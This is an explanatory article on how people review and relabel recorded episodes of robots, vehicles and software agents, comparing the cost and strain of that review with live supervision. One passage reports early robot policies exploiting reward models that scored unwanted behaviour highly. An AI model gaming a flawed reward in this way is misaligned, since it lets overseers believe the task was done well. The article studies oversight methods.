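# Retrospective human review and relabeling of logged agent episodes

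## What is retrospective review of an agent's episodes?

Retrospective review is a way of teaching an automated agent (such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that operates other software) by labelling recordings of what it has already done. The agent keeps a log as it works, and nobody has to watch it at the time. Later, people look at parts of the log and label what was dangerous, clumsy or fine, and engineers use those labels to train the next version.

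### Episodes, rewards and costs

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores on its behaviour. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Today it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and other readings and outputs an action. An episode is one recorded run from start to end, including what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. Many papers call an episode a "trajectory" or "rollout". A segment is a stretch of consecutive steps within an episode, and a clip is a segment that a reviewer watches as video.

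Suppose a hypothetical company runs a fleet of delivery robots on city pavements, with all figures here invented. The fleet logs 10,000 two-minute episodes, about 333 hours in all. In 200 of them, a robot passes too close to a pedestrian. Each close pass has a 5% chance of ending in contact, so about 10 do. In the other 190, the robot did the same thing and the pedestrian walked on, perhaps without noticing. Those 190 are near misses, meaning the robot ran a serious risk but no harm followed.

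The fleet's reward is its score for doing the task, say a fixed amount for each parcel that arrives, less something for lateness. A cost function scores how unsafe each step is, and engineers keep it apart from the reward. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, make the case for the split with self-driving cars. Time to the destination is an easy reward to write down. A formula that catches every aggressive lane change and risky overtake is hard to write, and expensive to compute as well, because it has to take in every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. Training then means looking for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays under a limit:

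$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le c_{max}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later steps count for less, and $c_{max}$ is a limit that the engineers set in advance. Chirra and colleagues allow the cost only two values, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, reasoning that people find a yes-or-no answer easier to give. For the delivery fleet, $c$ would be 1 at every step where a robot is too close to someone, and a fast delivery could not make up for more close passes than the limit allows. The engineers don't have $c$, so they have to get it from the reviewers' labels.

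### Watching live and watching later

The most direct way for a person to teach a robot to keep its distance is to watch it run and take over when it is about to go wrong. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) built their training method, *HG-DAgger*, around these takeovers and tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The human driver turned the wheel to take over, steered back to safety and pressed a button to return control. Only the driver's actions during takeovers joined the training data. The operator in *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot manipulation, follows much the same rule, overriding the robot when its motion is likely to cause failure or damage and letting go once it can recover. A takeover prevents the harm and also provides an example of the right action. It requires quick reactions, however, and Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote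 that their method does not suit domains where the expert cannot spot danger and respond in time.

In live scoring, the person watches the agent act and scores it without touching the controls. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes several such systems. In TAMER (2009), the person scores each bit of behaviour −1, 0 or 1. In the more recent GUIDE, the person can give any value between −1 and 1, and a model trained on those scores continues scoring after the person has left. The advantage of live scoring is that the agent adapts during the session. But the person has to keep up with the agent, and Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar stretches of behaviour. They think this is because expectations shift, with people rewarding an agent for trying early on and later only for making progress. Their plots show the variation in scores, but attributing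 it to this shift more than to random noise is their interpretation. For software agents, live feedback also requires timely notification and a responsive interface, among other things, according to *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of people working with agents built on language models.

In retrospective review, a person judges an agent's episode after it has ended. The reviewer can pause and rewind, and the agent does not have to wait for an answer. Chirra and colleagues require people to give feedback between rounds of training, because the agent may need to act in real time. The reviewer usually gives a verdict ("unsafe", or "better than that other clip") and seldom the action that the agent should have taken. People can supply actions after the fact, but Kelly and colleagues expect better ones from a driver who has uninterrupted control, because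 people steer by feeling how the car responds.

Missing feedback is also harder to interpret in live supervision than in retrospective review. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that a person volunteers from feedback that a person gives when asked. A live supervisor volunteers it. If she does nothing, an engineer may read that as approval, though she may have been looking at another robot. A reviewer mostly answers questions about clips that somebody else picked, so the engineers know the selection rule and can allow for it in training. With volunteered feedback, they would have to guess what drew the supervisor's attention.

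Reviewing episodes afterwards can save human hours and spare people the strain of constant readiness. But the recording may lack context that the reviewer needed, and a harmless ending may make a reckless pass look acceptable (psychologists call this outcome bias). The label also comes too late for the 10 or so pedestrians whom the robots touched in the invented example.

### The loop

Teams work in rounds. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, set out the whole cycle for a robot arm at DeepMind, and later systems vary its parts. A round goes roughly like this:

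1. The agent runs and its software logs everything. Cabi and colleagues kept every run of their arm whatever its purpose or quality, from human-steered demonstrations to random motion, and built up more than 400 hours of video.

2. A person or a rule chooses which episodes people will look at, a step known as triage. One reviewer watching the delivery fleet's whole log at normal speed would need more than eight 40-hour weeks, and 98% of the episodes would contain no close pass at all. Chirra and colleagues show people only those episodes that contain enough situations new to the reviewers.

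3. The reviewer watches. In the procedure of Chirra and colleagues the reviewer sees the entire episode before going through it again in segments of equal length.

4. The reviewer labels. For *FLORA* (2026), an open suite of models for processing robot data, annotators fill in one table per episode. Each row names an action, gives its start and end in seconds, and rates it as success, normal, suboptimal or failure, with a written description of the visible problem for the two worst ratings. A row for a delivery robot might read: passes pedestrian, 41 to 44 seconds, failure, less than an arm's length away.

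5. Engineers fit a model to the labels, usually a neural network that learns to predict the label from the recording. The model then scores all the episodes that nobody looked at. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, find this substitution wherever people judge robots: human verdicts cost too much to collect for everything, so they end up as training data for a cheaper checker.

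6. Engineers retrain the policy. If the labels have become a cost function, the new policy learns to earn reward while keeping its total cost under the limit. The labels can also serve as a filter: engineers drop the bad segments and train the policy to copy the actions in the rest, which is behaviour cloning.

7. The new policy goes out, and the logging starts again. Before that somebody should test it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot systems, put a validation step between training a new set of network weights and releasing it.

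Much of the appeal lies in step 5, where a small number of labels can be enough to score a large log. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used a simulated robot arm and about 8,000 logged episodes for each of four tasks, with half of the episodes available for learning the reward. Depending on the task, they used between 181 and 371 episodes marked only as successes, or between 16 and 47 with a label at every step. They fitted a reward model to these labels, scored the log with it, and trained policies that in several cases performed nearly as well as policies trained with the true reward. The labels came from the simulator rather than human annotators, so the experiment shows how few labels the method needs when they are correct, but not how often people label correctly.

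Systems differ in how much they rely on the log in step 6. Cabi et al. and Konyushkova et al. train the new policy entirely from stored episodes, which is called offline or batch reinforcement learning. Chirra et al. keep the old labels but update the policy on episodes it has just collected, so each round needs new runs.

Teams repeat the cycle of labelling and training because a new policy reaches situations that the old log hardly contains, where a reward model fitted to the old labels is unreliable. Cabi and colleagues found that their early reward models gave high scores to behaviour nobody wanted, which they called delusions, and that policies trained on those scores exploited the error. The errors came to light when the new policy ran on the real arm. An annotator then labelled some of the offending episodes, and the team refitted the model and trained again. After two or three such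 cycles per task, the scores were usually good enough.

Some retrospective labels are never used for training. In *I3L* (2026), a project on robots that move around and handle household objects, annotators watch episode videos and mark where each subtask begins and ends, but the researchers use those marks only for analysis. Separate records of live takeovers determine the training data.

### Human and automatic relabeling

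Relabeling an episode means replacing or adding to its existing label. The delivery company's log might list a run as a success because the parcel arrived on time, and a reviewer who watches the run might then mark three seconds of it as unsafe. The recording stays the same, but the new label changes how it is used in training. Cabi and colleagues relabel on a larger scale, since they can give an episode from one task a new set of scores for another. A run in which the arm was lifting a green block can then be used to train the arm to stack that block on a red one.

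Programs relabel episodes too, often with no person involved. A well-known example is Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains it in plain terms. When an agent misses its goal, the program changes the recorded goal to the place the agent actually reached, so the agent can learn from the failed run. If a delivery robot bound for number 12 stops at number 14, the run becomes an example of how to reach number 14. This helps the robot learn to navigate, but it doesn't by itself make the robot safer, because the new goal doesn't reflect whether the robot brushed past a child on the way.

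Other programs do work closer to a human reviewer's. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two operators supervise twelve robots live, and after each run a trained model divides it into stretches that made progress, idled, led to failure or recovered from it. *HELP* argues against having people do this step because manual inspection does not scale and human effort is better spent on takeovers. In another variant, later policies rewrite the actions in old episodes, though *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) cautions that several versions of a policy can agree and all be wrong.

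People and programs often share the work. For *Event2Reward* (2026), a project on learning rewards from robot recordings, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a first set of annotations, and people then annotated every retained run without seeing the model's annotations. A third party reviewed 1,370 of the 8,146 runs in one part of the collection. The checks had found no conflicts or missing information in the other 6,776. Auditors inspected a sample of 800 of these and found that 26 (3.25%) needed revision.

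A sensible way to distinguish human review from automatic relabeling is to trace a safety label back to its source. If the label comes from a person who looked at an episode and judged it, the method is human review, even if a model then scored many more episodes. If it comes from a rule or another policy, the relabeling is automatic. The source can be unclear. Chirra and colleagues, for instance, use "evaluator" for both a human observer and a system that computes the cost, so "feedback" in their sense doesn't necessarily involve a person watching an episode.

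## What do reviewers record?

The quickest label to record is whether the whole episode succeeded or failed. A simulator can report this automatically, but on a real robot a person has to supply it, as *FLORA* notes. For a task like stacking blocks, the reviewer may need only the last few frames. Even runs that a person steered need checking. Cabi and colleagues noticed that about 15% of their human demonstrations had not accomplished the task by the end of the recording.

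Some formats let reviewers record partial success. *FLORA* uses a scale from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success), on which a robot that topples a bottle without knocking it off the table gets a 3. It converts older yes-or-no labels to 5s and 1s and includes them in the same training set. *FLORA* also uses rubrics, in which each step of the task has two to five allowed scores and a person chooses one of them. The top scores for all the steps add up to 1.

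All of these measure whether the agent completed its task. In the invented delivery fleet, the 190 near misses would count as successes whenever the parcel arrived, and so might most of the 10 contacts. If the company instead asked reviewers whether anything unsafe happened, a whole-episode label would carry some safety information, but it wouldn't show engineers where in the two minutes of video the problem occurred.

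### Marking good and bad stretches

A reviewer records when something went wrong by marking the start and end of a stretch of the episode. In *FLORA*, each row in a table of timed actions marks one stretch, and software converts the rows into a label for every frame, at 30 frames a second. Frames are labeled normal by default. Each row's rating applies to the frames it covers ("success" counts as normal here), and where two rows overlap, the more severe rating applies. Rows can overlap because the recorded robots have two arms and can do two things at once. If the left hand holds a toy car steadily while the right hand drops a wheel, those frames are labeled as failure.

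This rule is sensible for safety, since competent steering shouldn't cancel out a close pass at the same moment. In *FLORA*, a later recovery also doesn't improve the rating of an earlier step, so a delivery robot that cuts in front of someone and then stops to give way would keep its bad rating for cutting in.

The "failure" label is too broad. It includes unsafe events and destructive mistakes, but also major task failures and anything that ends the robot's chance of finishing. A robot that drops a screw out of reach gets the same label as one that swings a drill into somebody's hand. Engineers who wanted a cost function from these labels would have to use the written descriptions to separate such cases. "Suboptimal" doesn't help much either, because it covers hesitant or inefficient actions. An annotator who doesn't notice a child at the edge of the picture might give that label to a robot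 that slowed down for a good reason.

Labeling every frame as normal by default saves work because an annotator can concentrate on the problems, but it also gives a stretch she judged to be fine the same label as one where she missed something. A live supervisor's silence is ambiguous in the same way, but to a greater degree.

*FLORA* tests how well a model can learn such labels, using 40 episodes that its reward model had not trained on. Sampled once a second, the episodes give 4,861 steps, of which people had labelled 81% normal, 13% suboptimal and 6% failure. The model found 53.3% of the failure steps, but it also labelled about 11% of the normal steps as failures. Because normal steps are so much more common, this meant roughly 430 false alarms and 160 correct detections. General-purpose models missed far more failures. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, found none of the 300 failure steps,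 although in one example it wrote that a wing had fallen onto the table and then rated the drop suboptimal. It had seen the event but drew the line between "suboptimal" and "failure" differently. That line is partly a convention, and human annotators presumably have to learn it from their guidelines too.

### Drawing a progress curve

Cabi and colleagues used a more continuous format in 2019, called reward sketching. The annotator sees a video with an empty graph beneath it and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot seems to be to finishing. As she moves the cursor along the time axis, the interface shows the matching frame. A green band at the top of the graph is for frames in which the robot has reached the goal.

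One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute by sketching. The robot's control loop ran ten times a second, so a minute of its activity contains 600 steps, and sketching seems to have gone at roughly playback speed. Sketching saved time because few episodes needed it. For the task of stacking a green block on a red one, people sketched 1,201 episodes in a dataset of about 37,900.

Annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others. They often disagreed about the scale, so that one person's 0.4 could be another's 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model mainly on the order of frames within an episode. If $s(x)$ is the height of the sketch at frame $x$ and $r(x)$ is the model's score, then for any two frames with $s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2$ the model pays a penalty of

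$$\max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

The penalty disappears once the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 above the worse one. Small wobbles in the curve have no effect on this term, and neither does the annotator's habit of drawing high or low. A second term does use the absolute height, but only to separate frames that reach the goal from frames that don't. (Another way around the scale problem is to ask only which of two clips is better.)

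Sketching works when a person can look at two moments and tell which is further along. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use for tasks where speed matters, or for cyclic motion such as walking. The first limitation is a problem for safety, because the danger of passing a pedestrian depends heavily on speed. The curve they asked for also measures only progress, so it rises when a delivery robot squeezes past someone at full speed on its way to the door.

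### Grana: boundaries plus quality marks

Drawing the curve by hand is harder when a task is long and includes setbacks. If a robot assembling a model aeroplane in nine subtasks drops a screw during the seventh, the annotator has to decide how far the curve should fall. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a reward model from NVIDIA whose annotators don't have to make that decision.

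They mark where each subtask ends and whether it ended in success. Inside the subtasks they mark two kinds of interval. "Suboptimal" means that the robot is doing badly but nothing has physically gone wrong, as when it holds a screw out of line with its hole. "Regressed" means that a physical failure has undone progress on the current subtask, as when it drops the screw. Everything unmarked is "nominal". A fixed rule then computes progress through the whole task:

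$$P_t = \frac{k_t + p_t}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of subtasks, $k_t$ is how many are complete at time $t$, and $p_t$ is progress through the current one, from 0 to 1. With six of nine subtasks done and the seventh half done, progress is 6.5/9. If the screw falls, $p_t$ returns to 0 and progress drops only to 6/9, because the wing that the robot attached earlier still counts.

Within a subtask, $p_t$ rises while the robot works, 20 times faster in nominal stretches than in suboptimal ones. An attempt that leads to completion ends at 1. An attempt that a failure cuts short ends at

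$$p_{last} = p_{cap}\,\min\left(1, \frac{T}{T_{min}}\right)$$

where $T$ is how long the attempt lasted. For inserting the screw, $p_{cap}$ is 0.95 and $T_{min}$ is 9 seconds, the fastest time in which the robot had reached that level in trials.

Cao and colleagues work through one recording. The robot handles the screw normally for about 8.3 seconds, which brings $p_t$ to 0.88, and then loses it. Over the next 19 seconds, it picks up the drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. None of this counts as progress, which stays at 6/9, whereas a curve based on elapsed time would have kept rising. The robot then takes about 10 seconds to pick up the screw and insert it, which brings progress to 7/9.

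Subtask boundaries and quality marks each make up for a weakness in the other. Boundaries alone would not record the dropped screw, because the subtask ended in success. If reviewers recorded only quality marks, the curve would fall to 0 and the six finished subtasks would lose their credit. Numbers are still needed, but engineers now choose them. For the screw, Cao and colleagues based $p_{cap}$ and $T_{min}$ on more than 20 trials, including some in which they caused failures on purpose.

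To find out what the format costs, Cao and colleagues had 12 annotators label 100 episodes, and two additional reviewers jointly assessed each annotation.

| What the annotator records | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores, entered directly | 2.6 | 76% |
| Quality intervals only | 1.4 | 90% |
| Subtask boundaries only | 1.1 | 96% |
| Boundaries and quality intervals | 1.5 | 90% |

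The combined format took a little over half the time of direct scoring, and reviewers sent back fewer annotations. Adding boundaries to the quality marks took only 0.1 minutes more on average. Marking boundaries alone was faster still, and Cao and colleagues say that on clean, successful runs it can give the same curve as the combined format. That helps little in safety work, where the runs that matter aren't clean. None of the formats was faster than watching the video once at normal speed.

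The acceptance figures measure how often annotations followed the protocol for their format, so an accepted annotation could still be wrong about what happened. A simple protocol is easier to follow, which may explain part of the 96%.

Some evidence suggests that the extra detail is useful in training. Cao and colleagues took a policy for each of two assembly tasks and trained it further on 20 demonstrations and 12 new runs, all of which had succeeded. A whole-episode label would have been the same for all 12 runs. When they instead weighted each action by *Grana*'s predicted progress, giving zero weight to actions that set the task back, the new policies succeeded in 75% and 67% of trials, compared with 50% and 42% for plain copying. Each figure is based on 12 trials, so the gap is three extra successes per task, and a smaller gap in a repeat would not be surprising.

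### Progress is not safety

*Grana*'s categories follow the task even more closely than *FLORA*'s. It describes nominal execution as execution that "follows the task normally". If the robot swings the drill past somebody's face on the way to the right hole, it loses no progress, and the definitions don't require the annotator to mark it. But a screw that drops harmlessly onto the table sets the subtask back to zero.

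There is also a difference in how the two quantities add up. When engineers turn a progress curve into a reward, they usually reward each step for the change in progress. Leaving discounting aside, these changes cancel over an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (P_{t+1} - P_t) = P_T - P_0$$

A robot that drops the screw twice and recovers both times earns the same total as one that never drops it. That is reasonable for assembling a toy plane, because the plane still gets built. A cost function, however, has to keep counting mistakes after a recovery. If a vehicle makes two close passes, both add to the total, and careful driving afterwards doesn't reduce it.

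### Describing the episode in words

A reviewer can also write down what the robot did. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk review 3,000 existing recordings of a robot arm at a desk. The workers described the robot's behaviour, if there was any, as a command, without a template to follow. Each recording received two descriptions, and the resulting 6,000 included 1,699 distinct instructions, such as "open the top left drawer", "Rub drawer handle" and "Hit the rack with the marker".

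Free text can help with safety because it lets a reviewer report a hazard that nobody had made a category for. How much of that information is kept depends on how engineers use the text. Nair and colleagues trained a model to compare an image from near the start of an episode with one from near the end and judge whether the change fulfils a command. Using this model, a real robot arm carried out five commands with an average success rate of 66%. But Nair and colleagues point out that the method can't capture anything that affects only the path and not the result, such as moving slowly. In the delivery fleet, the model would compare a picture of the depot with a picture of the doorstep. If a worker wrote "passes far too close to a woman with a pram", the model couldn't use the comment, because neither picture would show the incident.

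Phrasing every description as a command also favours episodes in which the robot accomplished something. Nair and colleagues filtered out the episodes in which workers wrote that the robot did nothing, which makes sense for learning to open drawers. But a safety reviewer would want to keep an episode in which a delivery robot waits at a kerb for 20 seconds while a school group goes by, even though a worker could describe that as doing nothing.

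Captions in *FLORA* give the intended action, so a failed attempt to insert a wire is still captioned as inserting a wire. Separate issue text beside a bad rating describes what went wrong and is attached to particular seconds of the video.

### Giving safety its own label

The cleanest solution is probably to ask reviewers about the safety property directly and record the answer separately from progress. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation* (Shah, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2022) did something close to this with 30 hours of recordings from a wheeled robot in an office park. It labelled the same log for several properties unrelated to reaching the destination, including whether the robot was on grass, in sunlight or on the pavement.

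People labelled runs for "on the sidewalk" by hand, frame by frame, which Shah and colleagues say was feasible only because there were few such runs. A simple rule based on the colours in the image could label grass and sunlight. In a third approach, people labelled a small part of the data, and an image classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. A delivery company would probably use the classifier, because a colour rule is unlikely to recognise a close pass.

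The separate label changed what the robot learned. With a reward for distance alone, its average score for driving on grass was 0.16 out of 1. Adding the grass label raised the score to 0.86, and the routes were nearly as efficient as before.

Shah and colleagues then converted the label back into a single reward. The robot loses 1 point for each step, or 0.25 if the step is on grass, so a route entirely over grass scores better than one with no grass unless it has at least four times as many steps. This tradeoff is harmless for a preference about terrain, but if the label meant "keeping a safe distance from people", the same arithmetic would favor going too close to people whenever that shortened the route enough.

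## Is it cheaper and calmer than supervising live?

All of these labels take people's time. Whether review takes less time than live supervision depends mostly on how much of the log people look at.

### Person-hours for the delivery fleet

The invented fleet's 10,000 two-minute episodes total about 333 hours. Suppose reviewers need 1.5 minutes per minute of video, as Cao and colleagues' annotators did when marking both subtask boundaries and quality.

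| Arrangement | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| One live supervisor per robot | 333 |
| One live supervisor per six robots | 56 |
| Review of all 10,000 episodes | 500 |
| Review of 650 flagged episodes | 33 |

Reviewing everything is the most expensive option, because a person writing detailed labels works more slowly than the robot runs. If one supervisor can watch $n$ robots and a reviewer needs $r$ minutes per minute of video, review costs less only when the share of the log that people look at, $f$, satisfies

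$$f < \frac{1}{n\,r}$$

The limit is two thirds of the log with one supervisor per robot, but drops to 11%, or about 1,100 episodes, with one per six robots. Six robots per person is plausible, since Zhai and colleagues had two operators supervise twelve. If one person could supervise all twelve, the limit would fall to about 560 episodes, and reviewing the 650 flagged episodes would cost more than supervising live.

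The answer also depends on $r$. The value of 1.5 comes from detailed marking of assembly work and may be much too high for simple yes-or-no labels. A reviewer might need only five seconds with the last few frames to tell whether a parcel arrived, or 14 hours for the entire log. Checking for safety takes longer because a close pass can happen at any point in the two minutes. Watching everything at double speed would take 167 hours, three times as long as supervising live with one person per six robots.

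A model can reduce the cost of labeling more than a faster reviewer can. If labels on 650 episodes are enough to train a model that scores the other 9,350, the company can label the whole log with 33 hours of review plus the engineers' time. Wan and colleagues warn that the cost of replacing people with a cheaper checker depends on how much its training data differ from the data it later scores. A model trained on clips from dry summer pavements might do badly in snow, and somebody would have to label more clips to find out.

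Models can make live supervision cheaper too. Wan and colleagues describe systems in which the robot asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, so nobody has to watch continuously. The fair comparison for a well-run review system may therefore be a live system that needs far fewer than 56 hours of supervision. Unlike later review, live supervision also lets a person stop a robot before it touches anyone.

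Review saves labour only when people look at a small part of the log or when a model extends a small set of labels to the rest.

### Reading the logs of software agents

The recording of an agent that operates software is mostly text and can be very long. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a project on agents that search for information, the failed episodes averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In ordinary English prose, that many tokens would be nearly 50,000 words and take more than three hours to read.

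The quickest human review among several recent projects took about 8 to 12 minutes per episode. It covered Trajel, a dataset of 225 episodes that Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) collected for *Beyond Final Answers*. In each episode, an agent answered a question about industrial equipment, such as whether a chiller's water flow showed anomalies. Reviewers recorded whether the agent had made something up or otherwise departed from the evidence or the task, what kind of error it was, where it began and why they thought so. At that rate, one reviewer would need 30 to 45 hours for the whole set and 1,300 to 2,000 hours for 10,000 such episodes.

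More detailed labels take longer. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators read every call to a language model or tool in order and recorded each error's category, evidence and impact. This took 30 minutes per episode for general assistant tasks and 40 for software repairs. Four rounds of verification raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes, and reviewers changed the labels on 5 to 6% of the calls they rechecked. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that TRAIL's labeling cost $38 per episode, with labour at $20 an hour. It estimates $9.20 for another dataset, Who&When, where annotators spent about 27.5 minutes on each of 184 episodes.

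In several projects, a model reads each episode before the annotators do. The *SearchAuditor* team judged unguided reading "prohibitively slow", so Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a few regions where the error might lie, and annotators checked, moved or discarded them. Human review can still be slow after a first pass like this. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators judged errors that a model had already flagged, but still needed about 20 minutes per episode on one set of tasks and 30 on another because they had to see each error in context.

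A model's first pass may also influence the people who check it. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents with 1,794 episodes and more than 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and two people reviewed each failed episode. The reviewers agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but some of that agreement may come from starting with a draft. Badave and colleagues told reviewers to judge each episode before looking at the model's verdict, and kappa between model and reviewer was only 0.456. In episodes where both had found an error, the model missed 15 of the 19 cases of faulty logic that people identified. A reviewer who only checks the model's suggestions would save time but could easily miss the same cases.

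Supervising these agents live is hardly easier, since the supervisor would have to read the same text at the agent's pace.

### Watching for rare events

A person watching one delivery robot live would see a close pass about once every 100 minutes. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the results. In the first major laboratory studies, published by Norman Mackworth from 1948, people watching for brief signals missed more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

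The decline in vigilance can set in within five minutes on some tasks, according to work that *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023) cites. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still dispute its cause. People may get worse at telling signals from noise, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes theories that prolonged monitoring is itself stressful and demanding. If those theories are right, a supervisor can finish a shift exhausted even if no robot did anything wrong.

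The delivery job looks worse than the classic experiments in one respect, which is that its signals are rarer. Three performance curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. A supervisor would get 0.6 close passes an hour with one delivery robot and 3.6 with six, spread over six screens.

Reviewers have the same problem if they watch the log from beginning to end, since only 2% of the episodes contain a close pass. Triage makes close passes more common among the clips they watch. If half of the 200 close passes were among the 650 flagged episodes, a reviewer would see one in every six or seven clips. In a 1960s experiment where signals appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials, people detected more of them when they were more common. They also raised more false alarms, so a reviewer whose clips often contain close passes may become too ready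 to see danger.

Breaks are also easier to arrange. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A reviewer can take that break without leaving six robots unwatched. Her manager could also mix in clips with known answers and tell her how she did, the kind of feedback that helped in Mackworth's studies.

### Reacting in time

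A live supervisor who is paying attention still has to act quickly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from automated cars. Across 520 cases in one earlier analysis, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the car's request to start deliberately steering or braking. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers took much longer than the average.

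A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers about four metres in 2.72 seconds, and many close passes would be over by then. The drivers in these studies were also responding to an alert, whereas the fleet's supervisor may have to notice the danger without one, perhaps while looking at a different robot.

An alert helps only if it comes early enough. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars issued takeover requests about half a second before leaving their lane. But Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse when the warning time is unnecessarily long, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

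People can also take over in time but choose a poor action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference model that estimates how soon the arm can finish the task after a given action. The person's action scored higher than the robot's own in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of the takeovers left the arm further from finishing than before.

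Corrections also scored worse than demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the whole task. The arm needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a corrective action as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times as many after an action from a human demonstration. Corrections scored worse for every participant. The comparison may be unfair to corrections, because a takeover can begin in an awkward position that a demonstration would seldom reach. People also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, so a takeover may start well after the mistake that prompted it.

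These figures measure speed at a task, not safety. A person who pulled the arm back from an obstacle would lose points, and so might one who grasped an object from a side the reference model didn't favour. Imperfect corrections were still useful. When Teegavarapu and colleagues treated them as hints about what to try, robots reached success rates 10 to 50% higher than with competing methods. The study had no reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have judged the same moments better from a recording.

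### The strain of reviewing

A reviewer has no such deadline and can pause at the close pass, replay it and ask a colleague. But the colleague's time costs money. Having two people review each of the 650 flagged episodes would take 65 hours, more than the 56 hours needed for live supervision at six robots per person.

No published study appears to have measured workload for both live takeovers and later review on the same task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) comes closest. Twelve people compared pairs of simulated clips in which a robot arm carried a coffee cup, then filled in a standard NASA workload questionnaire. The paper compares their scores with those of 12 other people, from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand.

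Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparing clips and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for clips and 24.2 for the arm, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so there is little sign that comparing clips took less mental effort. Neither group had to catch a robot's mistake within seconds, so the comparison leaves out the part of live supervision that seems most stressful.

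Clear instructions may matter as much as the choice between live and recorded review. In the same experiment, workload fell when people learned which aspect of the motion the robot was uncertain about, such as its distance from a laptop. Some participants disliked concentrating on one aspect, and their unease seems justified for safety review, because a reviewer whose instructions mention only pedestrians may pay less attention to a cyclist.

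Reviewing many clips can exhaust people even when nothing is urgent. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed 10 adults with paralysis recordings of a robot preparing a meal in a kitchen. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped the session at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had completed about 41 comparisons, and they reported a heavy workload. Commenting freely on the recordings, in speech or text, took about six minutes and felt much easier. People without motor impairments would presumably last longer, but at the same pace all 153 comparisons would take them nearly two hours.

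Triage reduces the volume and monotony of the work, but it also concentrates the unpleasant material. With 10 contacts in 333 hours, someone supervising a single delivery robot would see about one in a working week. A reviewer could see all 10 in her 33 hours, and replay each several times to find the second it began. That may be bearable when a parcel robot brushes against a coat, but reviewing a fleet of cars could mean repeatedly watching people get badly hurt.

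## Which episodes should people look at?

Someone has to decide which parts of the log people will watch. *SMc2f* (2026), a project on searching driving logs, reports that a single car in a driving fleet can record terabytes of data an hour, most of it showing routine events such as cruising on a highway or waiting at a traffic light.

The operator of a vehicle fleet can narrow its logs in stages. Fixed rules pick out events such as hard braking, and a trained model scores the rest for risk. Engineers search for episodes similar to known failures. Reviewers then watch a random sample of the remaining episodes to estimate how much the earlier stages missed.

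### Triggers set in advance

A trigger is a rule, written before the robots go out, that flags an episode when something measurable happens. The obvious triggers for the delivery fleet are hard braking, contact, a takeover by a remote operator and a complaint from the public. They take little compute, and a takeover also provides a rough label, because someone thought it was necessary.

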